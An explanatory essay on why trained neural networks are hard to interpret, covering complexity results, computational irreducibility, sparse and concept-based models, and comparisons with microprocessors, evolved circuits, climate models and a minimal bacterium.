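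A popular automated method, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works in a similar way. It removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the network's behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is well suited to finding groups with one known essential neuron, but unlikely to solve the harder problems. That would explain why it finds interesting circuits but sometimes keeps unnecessary components or produces circuits that fail on new inputs.

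All of these proofs concern the worst case. They show that no fast method would work on some networks, assuming computer scientists are right that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. They don't show that the networks people train are among these, and training might produce structures that make the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far counts against this, but they point out that researchers can translate some of the intractable problems into a standard type of logic puzzle that existing programs often handle well in practice.

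People can also understand a network without solving any of these problems. Nanda and colleagues recognised the trigonometry in the clock-arithmetic network without searching through every group of neurons. The proofs limit what an automatic method can guarantee for every network, but people usually understand something by having a good idea about a particular case.

### Computations without shortcuts

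Good ideas won't help if there is nothing simple to find. Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that training usually produces systems like this. His argument relies on what he calls computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than going through its steps. A clock is reducible, because anyone can find where the hour hand will be in a million hours by dividing a million by twelve and moving the hand forward by the remainder, which is four hours.

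Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible process is Rule 30, a pattern of black and white cells that grows row by row from a single black cell. Each new cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if exactly one of two things is true: the left neighbour is black, or at least one of the other two cells is black. There is no known formula for the millionth cell in the middle column that avoids working through the rows above. Rule 30's irreducibility was still a conjecture in 2019, when Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether a shortcut exists.

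An irreducible computation can't be predicted without running it, but it can still be traced step by step and described briefly. Anyone can follow the steps of Rule 30, and the full rule fits in a few sentences. To show that trained systems have no short explanation, Wolfram also has to claim that there is usually no simple reason why their computations achieve their goals.

Wolfram's evidence comes from simple systems that he trained by trial and error. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that lasted exactly 40 steps and then died out. A computer made random changes to a rule with 27 entries, each set to one of three colours, and discarded changes that took the pattern further from the goal. Separate runs reached the goal in ways that looked quite different, and Wolfram could see no clear mechanism in any of them. In another experiment, the pattern had to last 50 steps, and the computer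 chose between two rules at each point in a grid. Wolfram knew that using the second rule at a single well-chosen point would work, but training normally produced a messier solution.

Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. He thinks people can trace every step of a trained system but can't expect a "global human-level explanation" of what it does. His claim is about what training produces, whereas Stein and Raidl argued that the process of training may be irreducibly opaque.

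Wolfram allows that every irreducible system contains exceptions, which he calls pockets of reducibility, where simple laws hold, as they do for a gas made of jostling molecules. He isn't sure that people will learn anything they want to know from the pockets in neural networks.

The 50-step experiment shows that training can miss a simple solution. The general conclusion is weaker. Wolfram infers that his systems are irreducible largely because they look complicated and he can't see how they work, but the clock-arithmetic network's weights don't look like trigonometry either until someone knows what to look for. That network also shows that training sometimes finds a compact method. Most of Wolfram's systems learned through random changes, while large networks learn through gradient descent, which may favour different solutions.

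### Coincidences and reasons

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, suspect that whenever a network does something remarkable, there is a reason for it in the network's structure. In the center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman traces the idea to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. According to Gowers, an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were threes, mathematicians would expect someone to find an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

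To make this precise, Neyman considers reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. One such circuit might turn strings of 60 binary digits into strings of the same length. About 1.1 trillion of its possible inputs end in twenty zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, about a million of those would produce outputs that also end in twenty zeros. The chance that none would is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵,⁰⁰⁰.

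Some circuits nevertheless have this property. One flips every digit, so an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones, and this one-sentence explanation covers all 1.1 trillion cases.

Neyman conjectures that something similar holds for every circuit with the property. He proposes that there is a fast checking procedure that takes in a circuit and a string of advice. Some reasonably short advice would make the checker accept each circuit with the property, while no advice would make it accept 99% of random circuits. ("Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the advice length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.) The advice serves as the explanation, as the designer's notes did in the search for a group of neurons.

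Nobody has proved the conjecture. Neyman shows that deciding whether a circuit has the property is at least as hard as a large family of problems that computer scientists consider intractable. If he had written 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would mean that whenever a puzzle of a certain broad kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt that. He suspects that even the 99% version, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. The case for it is mainly the intuition about coincidences, with some support from experiments. Neyman says that small circuits with the property had obvious structure that explained it.

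Wolfram's small systems don't refute the conjecture, because it doesn't cover mild coincidences. Jacob Hilton, who also works at the Center, explains that if each of about 1,000 possibilities has a 1% chance of coming true, around ten will, and nobody should look for a reason in every case. Wolfram's rule with 27 entries and three colours has 3²⁷ versions, or about 7.6 trillion. If one version in a million lasted exactly 40 steps by chance, training would have 7.6 million such versions to find.

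Luck can't explain the 60-digit circuits in this way. Neyman's recipe for random circuits of that size (400 layers of 20 gates) can produce fewer than 10⁷⁰,⁰⁰⁰ different circuits. If each has a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵,⁰⁰⁰ chance of having the property, we shouldn't expect any of them to have it by luck.

The implications for large neural networks are less clear. The Center's researchers think a network's low error on its training data is surprising enough to need an explanation. But a trillion weights can take so many combinations of values that, by Hilton's kind of counting, vast numbers of networks would pass any feasible test by luck. Training doesn't pick networks at random, so this counting doesn't show that training finds the lucky ones. It does mean the conjecture could be true of reversible circuits without settling the matter for language models.

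Even if all networks have explanations of this kind, people may not be able to use them. Neyman says that the Center wants explanations that a program can use, for example to notice when a network reaches its usual answer by an unusual route, and that humans needn't be able to understand them. He thinks an explanation could probably be not much longer than the circuit it explains, but for a model with a trillion weights this might still take tens of thousands of years to read. Wolfram could therefore be right that large networks have no explanation at a human scale, even if Neyman is right that their behaviour has a reason that a computer can check.

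The Alignment Research Center has since adopted a more concrete, predictive goal. In *Competing with sampling*, it aims to learn more about a network's outputs than people can by running the network on random inputs. This is possible for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and fires if the total is at least 50. It will fire about once in 3.5 million runs, so a tester would probably need millions of runs to see it fire. Someone who can read the weights can calculate the same figure with a formula for coin tosses, since a total of at least 50 requires at least 75 heads in 100 tosses. The calculation gets much harder when neurons feed into one another, because their inputs are no longer independent. But a good estimate of how often a network fails would be useful even if nobody could predict which inputs cause the failures.

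### Limits that networks share with brains

Nobody could trace a human brain by hand either. Just counting its 100 trillion synapses at one a second would take over three million years. A computer can trace an artificial network exactly because the network is digital, not because people made it.

The results about finding circuits don't depend on where a network came from. If a brain circuit works enough like the networks in Adolfi and colleagues' proofs, finding its smallest working part is just as hard in the worst case. They mention earlier studies that asked a few similar questions about biological networks, represented abstractly as points and connections.

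Wolfram expects irreducibility in nature as well as in machines. He thinks biological evolution also settles on whatever happens to work, and that there may never be a traditional mathematical science of brains. If he is right, trained networks and brains will be hard to explain for the same reason, and having made the networks won't help.

Makers can, however, affect how hard their products are to understand. Under assumptions that most cryptographers accept, they can deliberately scramble a program so that it still works but nobody can feasibly tell from its full code which of several equivalent methods it uses. They can also make a product easier to understand. When Wolfram built one of his grids by hand from a logical formula, it was considerably larger than the ones training had found for the same task, but he could use the formula to see what each part was doing.

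## What changes when a network is built to be understood

Wolfram could follow the grid he built by hand. If the design-history argument is right, neural networks should also become less opaque when people make them differently. Researchers have tried translating a written program into weights, forcing most of a network's weights to zero, and having a network make its predictions through named concepts.

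### Compiling a program into weights

A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a machine can run. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that produces the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and layers that process each position separately.

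One program reports, at each letter of a text, the fraction of letters so far that are x. It marks each letter with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to and including each letter. For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr first turns the program into a diagram of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then builds a piece of network for each operation, using an ordinary layer for the marking and an attention layer for the averaging. Tracr arranges these pieces so that each comes after the ones whose results it uses, gives every variable its own space in the network's memory, and writes out the weights. The finished network stores 14 numbers at each position, 12 that describe the input and two that hold the mark and the average.

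The programmer of a compiled network knows the algorithm before the network exists and can say what each weight is for. This makes compiled networks useful for testing interpretability tools, because researchers can compare a tool's explanation with the known algorithm. Conmy and colleagues tested their automated circuit-finding method this way. But someone has to write the program first. The published examples do things like sorting numbers and checking whether brackets balance, and Lindner and colleagues think people will probably never compile a full language model.

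Giving every variable its own space is wasteful, so they also trained a compiled network with gradient descent to fit its memory into fewer numbers, keeping all the other weights fixed. The letter-counting network still worked with six numbers per position instead of 14.

A network that sorts numbers changed more. Its program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. For 30, 10, 20, the places are 2, 0, 1, counting from zero. The compiled network stores a place as a row of switches with only one on, so place 2 is 0, 0, 1. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but it seemed to store each place as a single number on a scale, even though Lindner and colleagues had penalised it for departing from the original's intermediate results.

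Anyone who relied on the original program would now look for a row of switches that the network no longer used. The researchers could still use the program to see which variable to check, but a record of the reasons for a network's design is accurate only while the network still matches it.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) let training choose the weights but limited how many could be nonzero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. They began with every weight in use and tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end. For a network of the shape they usually used, that would leave about 400,000 of around 400 million weights.

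Each neuron in such a network has only a few connections, which makes it harder for training to spread one concept across many neurons. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark.

For each task, the researchers searched for a small circuit that could do the job with every other component frozen at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code about equally well. Disabling just the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, which is evidence that the model had been using it.

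The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string ends, an attention layer finds the position where the first neuron fired and copies the second neuron's value from that position. The model then prints the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and classifies the list as nested if the average is high. This works on short lists. If a nested list begins with two opening brackets, the average after 10 tokens is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for a simple list. But after 100 tokens the nested list's average is only 0.02, which is lower than the simple list's average after 10.

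Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Such lists also caused this mistake in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake the researchers hadn't yet seen is better evidence for the explanation than its fit with the cases that suggested it.

The designers of a sparse network know in advance only that it will have few connections, and they still have to find out what those connections do. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. Even so, the main parts of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which played no role in the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit had hundreds, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing which task to look for. In harder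 tasks, they often found a concept spread over several components that also did other jobs.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense ones. The tests used small existing models, including one from Gao and colleagues, so they strengthen the case for sparsity but don't show that it works at a larger scale.

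The main obstacle is computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips get their speed from moving and multiplying weights in large blocks, and most of that work is wasted when a block is nearly all zeros. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Mistral Large 4 uses roughly a thousand times as many for each token.

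When Gao and colleagues made a network larger but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became more capable and easier to interpret. They also trained a sparse model to imitate a dense one step by step, with a translator between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to print the other mark. A sparse model might therefore help people study an ordinary model in practical use.

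### Putting names inside the network

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first estimates how strongly each named concept on a list applies, then works out its answer from those estimates alone. A network for identifying birds might estimate "red breast" and "thin beak" before it answers "robin". If it gets a bird wrong, a person can see which estimate was off and correct it. But if two species differ only in the colour of their legs, and leg colour isn't on the list, the network can't tell them apart. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies this loss of information as a common reason such models are less accurate.

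Researchers have recently begun to build language models around concepts. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that designers should decide how a model represents concepts from the start, as they decide how its attention works, instead of trying to recover the concepts after training. The company Guide Labs did this on a fairly large scale with a model of eight billion weights, which it released in February 2026. In the announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company claimed that people could trace any token the model produced to the input, to concepts they could understand, and to its training data. (For the training data, this means finding similar passages, which may not have caused the output.)

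The company needed a list of concepts and training text labeled to show where each one appeared. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that no suitable list existed. They had another language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 500 million tags. They grouped these tags into 33,732 concepts, covering topics, tone and other matters, then trained a smaller model to label the rest of the text.

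Just before Steerling-8B chooses a token, it has summarised the text so far as a long row of numbers. A concept module splits this row into contributions from named concepts, contributions from unnamed concepts that the model found for itself, and a remainder. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible token splits in the same way:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

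Suppose the word "goal" gets a score of 3.0, made up of 1.5 from "football", 0.6 from "ambition", 0.7 from unnamed concepts and 0.2 from the remainder. We can tell without running an experiment that removing the contribution of "football" and leaving the rest unchanged would cut the score to exactly 1.5. People can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

The designers of Steerling-8B therefore know in advance the names of thousands of concepts and how each one adds to a token's score. They don't know in advance what the model's unnamed concepts are, and these far outnumber the named ones. Guide Labs says in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) that it easily found thousands of concepts it had never trained the model to learn, including one for British spellings and one for typing errors.

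They also don't know how the model determines which concepts apply. The concept module contains only about 4% of the weights, and nearly all the rest belong to a transformer that turns text into the row of numbers. A user can learn that "football" made "goal" more likely, but not how the model identified the text as being about football. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

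Their figures for how much of a prediction passes through concepts include unnamed concepts as well as named ones. In the "goal" example, this measure would be 2.8 out of 3.0, or 93%, although the named concepts contributed only 70%.

To test whether the concepts made sense to people, nine volunteers looked at lists of words typical of 100 of the concepts. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses and found the list incoherent in 17%. In a second test, which covered only 34 concepts, people rated the language model's names for concepts at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had suggested. They rated decoy names much lower. This test showed that the names suited the word lists, which came from the labelled texts, but not that Steerling-8B uses the concepts in the same sense.

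By the company's figures, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train. Those models differ from it in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance. Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the module on the same data. They conclude that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computing power, rather than one that grows with size. This is plausible because the module leaves most of the network unchanged, but for the same reason it explains only the last step.

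### What a concept's name leaves out

Naming a component after a concept can be misleading even when the arithmetic is exact, because the component may predict that concept well and still carry information about something else (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*).

Suppose a bank's network estimates how likely it is that an applicant has a steady job, then approves the loan if the estimate is at least 0.8. Training rewards the network for predicting who repaid past loans, and in the old records people from richer neighbourhoods repaid more often. The network might learn to give applicants with steady jobs 0.95 if they live in a rich neighbourhood and 0.75 if they live in a poor one, while giving everyone without a steady job less than 0.5. The estimate would still perfectly separate applicants with steady jobs from those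 without. But the network would turn down an applicant with a steady job because she lives in a poor neighbourhood, and the bank would tell her that her "steady job" score was too low.

Researchers use the term "concept leakage" when a concept in a network contains information that its name doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. Their formula would correctly predict how changing that concept affects the output, but the name "sports" would describe only part of what the concept contains.

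They try to prevent leakage by feeding the correct labels to the later part of the model, always at the start of training and less often as it goes on. Each label is either 0 or 1, so it can't also carry a hint about the neighbourhood. Once in service, though, the model has to use its own estimates, which can. Training also discourages overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but a named concept could still carry extra information that the unnamed ones don't. Almudévar and colleagues propose penalising any information in a component beyond what is needed to predict its concept. In the bank's network, this would push the estimates of 0.95 and 0.75 towards each other.

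The concepts in *Steerling-8B* affect its decisions, because their contributions are part of the score that determines which token the model prints. In a forum post about the model, one reader worried that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any such effect. Leakage makes this worry partly justified. The component called "steady job" does affect the bank's decision, but partly for reasons unrelated to jobs. Even if the bank had chosen the name itself, it would have to compare applicants who had similar jobs but lived in different places to find this out.

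### Why not use a simpler model?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare should build interpretable models instead of using opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. She thinks such explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm.

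Suppose a bank uses a black-box model to decide on loans and a short list of rules to explain its decisions, and the two agree on 95 applicants out of 100. The other five get an explanation that can't be right, because the rules would have led to the opposite decision. Even for the 95, the model may have reached the same answer for another reason. If the rules predict who will repay about as well as the model does, the bank could decide with the rules instead, and then every explanation would be true.

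*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed mainly for low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where an occasional error does little harm. It argues that high-stakes decisions probably never require a black box, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. One of its examples comes from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with another company's secret model.

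Rudin's argument works best when the inputs already mean something to people, such as an applicant's income and missed payments. A developer can then build a simple model and measure how much less accurate it is, if at all, than a complicated one.

Understandable models are harder to build for language. A model that gave each word a fixed number of points and added them up would be easy to follow, but it couldn't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Nobody knows how to write rules that would produce good answers to ordinary questions, so nobody can compile a chatbot with Tracr.

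This objection doesn't excuse a bank that uses an opaque model for loans, because counting missed payments doesn't require a language model. It also doesn't show that an understandable language model is impossible, because developers can train a network under constraints without writing its rules. But so far they have had to give up either range or a complete explanation. Gao and colleagues could follow a circuit from input to output, but only for simple tasks in small models that take a lot of compute. Steerling-8B can write about a wide range of subjects, but its concepts explain only the final step, where it chooses among tokens.

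### Notes or simplicity

A compiled network has both notes on every part and an unusually tidy structure, so it can't show which of these makes it easy to understand. Comparing sparse and dense networks is more useful, because training set the weights in both and neither came with notes on what its neurons do. The sparse networks were still much easier to follow, so the difference must come from their structure.

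The limit on nonzero weights is part of a network's history, as a defender of the design-history argument could point out, and it explains how the network came to be simple. But the limit made the network easier to understand by changing its structure, so someone who downloaded a sparse model without knowing how OpenAI had trained it could trace the quotation-mark circuit just as well.

Having descriptions of a network's concepts still saves time. In Steerling-8B, named and unnamed concepts add to a token's score in the same way, but only the named ones came with descriptions. To learn what an unnamed concept stands for, someone has to study when it is active and which words it makes more likely, as Guide Labs did for thousands of them. Because of leakage, though, careful users would have to check a named concept in much the same way.

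Notes or a simpler structure may not be enough to explain everything a language model does. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, and that people might need other AI systems to understand them. They also admit that capable models may do some tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", and Wolfram expects this of most trained systems.

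## Artifacts that are opaque and natural systems that are not

People find some artifacts harder to understand than some natural systems, as we would expect if a simple structure helps people understand a network more than its maker's notes do. We can compare such cases by asking whether anyone specified the parts and whether anyone can observe them. Some systems stay opaque even when both are true.

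### Three ways to know a program

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three things a person can know about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

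Someone may know that a program alphabetizes names by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, without knowing which lines of code compare the names or how those lines fit together. Someone who knows both may still be puzzled to find Émile listed after Zoe. To explain that, they have to look at the particular run, in which the machine stored the É in Émile as a higher number than Z.

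Creel gives similar examples from science. Cosmic rays can flip stored bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, which corrupts the data even if the code is perfect. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model with two standard software packages and found coding errors that other cosmologists hadn't noticed.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, an engineer who knows a neural network's weights and how training works still lacks functional transparency if they don't know what algorithm the network learned. Creel's terms are meant for computer systems and apply to a cell or a worm only by analogy, but they still help describe what knowledge people lack in each case.

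### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording used the methods of neuroscience to study the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand at every level. It ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had used microscope photographs to work out how the chip's 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) connect, and had built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record or disable any transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. This gave them the kind of access that Olah has to artificial networks and that neuroscientists lack.

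"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled the transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. All three games still started in 1,565 cases, and none did in 1,560. The other 385 transistors stopped some games but not others, so a careless experimenter might have wrongly concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

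No transistor in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. Part of the chip adds binary digits, for example, and has to produce a carry when both digits are 1. If Donkey Kong needs a carry while it starts up and Space Invaders doesn't, breaking a transistor in the carry circuit will stop only Donkey Kong, even though the transistor is there to help add numbers.

Other methods also found patterns that did little to explain how the chip works. Some transistors switched at rates that varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. In a brain, this might suggest cells that control brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they showed had no direct role in it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found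 that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect its accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Engineering students learn a much better explanation. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and turns on the parts that carry it out, such as an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording had a complete map of the wiring and could record everything in each run, but their analyses didn't recover this hierarchy. In Creel's terms, they had run transparency but didn't get functional or structural transparency from it.

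The experiment doesn't prove that people need a designer's notes, because Jonas and Kording used only standard methods and watched only three games starting up. They suggest that simpler code, such as a program that repeats one sum, might have made the disabling experiments more informative. They also think that someone who understood binary numbers might be able to find an adder by looking for one. That person would be using general knowledge of how people build computers, not notes on this chip. A neuroscientist has no comparable textbook of parts to look for in a brain.

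### A circuit that nobody designed

Conventional engineers avoid opacity partly by limiting how components can affect one another. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, removed those limits. He used a chip that software can rewire, and had a computer search for a way to make a grid of 100 cells in one corner distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The output was supposed to stay at a different voltage for each tone.

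A string of 1,800 binary digits determined what each cell did and which neighbours it connected to. The computer started with 50 random strings, tried each on the real chip, and scored it by how much the chip's average output differed between the tones. It kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and mutating strings, choosing higher-scoring ones more often. It repeated this for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

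The final circuit distinguished the tones without any visible error, although many people had thought this impossible because the circuit had no clock. Each cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of even the higher tone lasts more than 20,000 times as long. To see which cells the circuit needed, Thompson fixed as many as he could at constant values without affecting its performance. He could not fix the remaining 32.

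Several of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output, yet holding one of them at a constant value badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells were influencing their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. The chip's designers had meant its cells to work as logic gates, with voltages that stand for 0 or 1, but the search scored only the output, so the circuit could rely on any physical effect in the silicon.

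The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked across the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but became unreliable when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Knowing all 1,800 digits therefore wasn't enough to know how the circuit worked. People also needed run transparency, including knowledge of the physical properties of the small patch of silicon it ran on.

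Later investigators found that the circuit decided between the tones within 200 billionths of a second after an input pulse ended. They couldn't find any activity in its wired loops during the pulse that would have let it measure the pulse's length. Routing an internal signal out of the chip to measure it sometimes stopped the circuit from working. So in at least one way, these 32 cells were harder to study than an artificial network with billions of weights, whose activity researchers can record without disturbing it.

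According to Thompson, human designers avoid such results by breaking a system into parts they can understand separately, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at higher levels. The adder in the microprocessor is understandable because its designers did this, but nothing in Thompson's search required a design to be organized this way.

### Code that people wrote and can't follow

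The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that large programs can become incomprehensible even when people wrote every line and can read the code. Many programmers add to such a program over the years. By the time people depend on it, most of the original programmers have moved on, and no single person or small team understands how it works.

Suppose a payroll program rounds one group's overtime up when it should round down. A programmer who can't find the cause adds a line that takes a penny off the total. Years later, someone else corrects the rounding, and the workers are now paid a penny too little. The correction was right, but it made the program's results worse because the line that subtracts the penny was still there, possibly thousands of lines away.

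A fix like the missing penny is a kludge, a patch that makes a program work but has no principled reason behind it. Kludges are common in climate models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans and ice. Such a model can have several million lines of code (Jebeile and Crucifix 2020, *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*). Part of the code comes from well-known physics. But clouds and turbulence are too small for the model's grid, so modellers use sub-models called parameterizations to represent their overall effect (O'Loughlin 2023, *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*).

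Modellers also tune these sub-models, adjusting uncertain numbers until the whole model behaves realistically. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (Lenhard, 2016) argues that parameterization, tuning and kludging gradually destroy the separation between a model's parts. For example, if modellers tune the cloud sub-model to make up for an error in the ocean sub-model, nobody can judge the cloud sub-model on its own, and correcting the ocean error may make the forecast worse.

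Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, conclude that complex climate models are extremely difficult or even impossible to understand analytically. Analytic understanding, as Creel quotes them, means being able to say how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures. A recent difficulty fits their account. Several models that contributed to the latest Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report gave unusual values for climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Finding out why was "no easy task", according to *Fixing high ECS models* (2022).

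In Creel's terms, kludges prevent functional transparency, because a patch can change the algorithm a model carries out. The code's size and gradual growth prevent structural transparency. Reading the code line by line doesn't solve either problem, just as reading every weight doesn't explain a neural network.

People still understand why the climate is warming. *The strategy of model building in climate science* argues that the people who build the most advanced models can't understand them, but that much simpler models can help people understand the climate. A scientist can use a simple model to explain why carbon dioxide traps heat and still be unable to explain why a large model predicts a particular amount of warming.

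### A genome that people assembled

In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium, JCVI-syn3.0, with only 473 genes. It is still the smallest bacterium that can survive in a nutrient-rich laboratory medium without other cells. The researchers started from a synthetic copy of a natural bacterium's genome, which had 901 genes. According to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, they first designed a minimal genome from existing knowledge of the genes, but it didn't produce a living cell. So they disrupted genes at random and sorted them by how badly the cell grew without them.

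The researchers knew every gene in the finished cell and had chosen to keep each one. But *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) reports that they couldn't give a specific function for 149 of the 473 genes, or about 31%. For 79 of the 149, they couldn't even name a broad functional category.

Biologists have since reduced the number of unexplained genes. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, began with 56 protein-coding genes that still had no informative description. They compared the proteins' sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins and found informative similarities for 16, leaving 40. These are computer predictions that still need laboratory tests, so the true number could be higher.

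Some of the predictions raised new questions. One gene resembles an antitoxin gene, whose product protects a bacterium from a toxin it makes. The designers had removed the matching toxin, yet later experiments suggested that the cell grows worse without the antitoxin. Mushegian and colleagues think the gene may have another function as well. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, attribute some of the mystery to kludges that arose because evolution has to build each new function from existing structures.

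The makers of this cell were like programmers who delete lines from someone else's program until it barely runs. They can list every gene that is left and know that most of them can't be removed without causing trouble, but they don't always know why. In an improved version, they put 19 genes back, and the time the cells took to double in number fell from about three hours to about two.

### Planets and weak connections

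If a lack of design made things opaque, planetary orbits should be hard to understand. Instead, a one-line law that Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century describes how long each planet takes to go around the Sun:

T² = a³

Here T is the time in years and a is the average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last √(5.2³), or about 11.9 Earth years, which matches its actual length. Isaac Newton later used gravity to explain Kepler's law.

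In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described the structure that makes systems like this easy to study. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Each part behaves almost as if the others weren't there over a short time, and over a longer time the others matter mainly through their overall effect.

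Astronomers can study the Sun and any one planet largely apart from the rest of the solar system. Even at its closest, Jupiter pulls on the Earth about 18,000 times more weakly than the Sun does, so astronomers can work out the Earth's orbit fairly well without considering Jupiter, then add the smaller pulls as corrections. In the 1840s, when Uranus was straying from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Climate modellers can rarely trace an error to its source this precisely.

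The planets' weak pulls on one another do eventually add up. Over 100 million years or so, tiny errors in measuring the planets' positions grow until nobody can predict where in its orbit the Earth will be. Which simplifications work also depends on the question. Astronomers can treat Jupiter as a single point to study its orbit, but not to study its storms.

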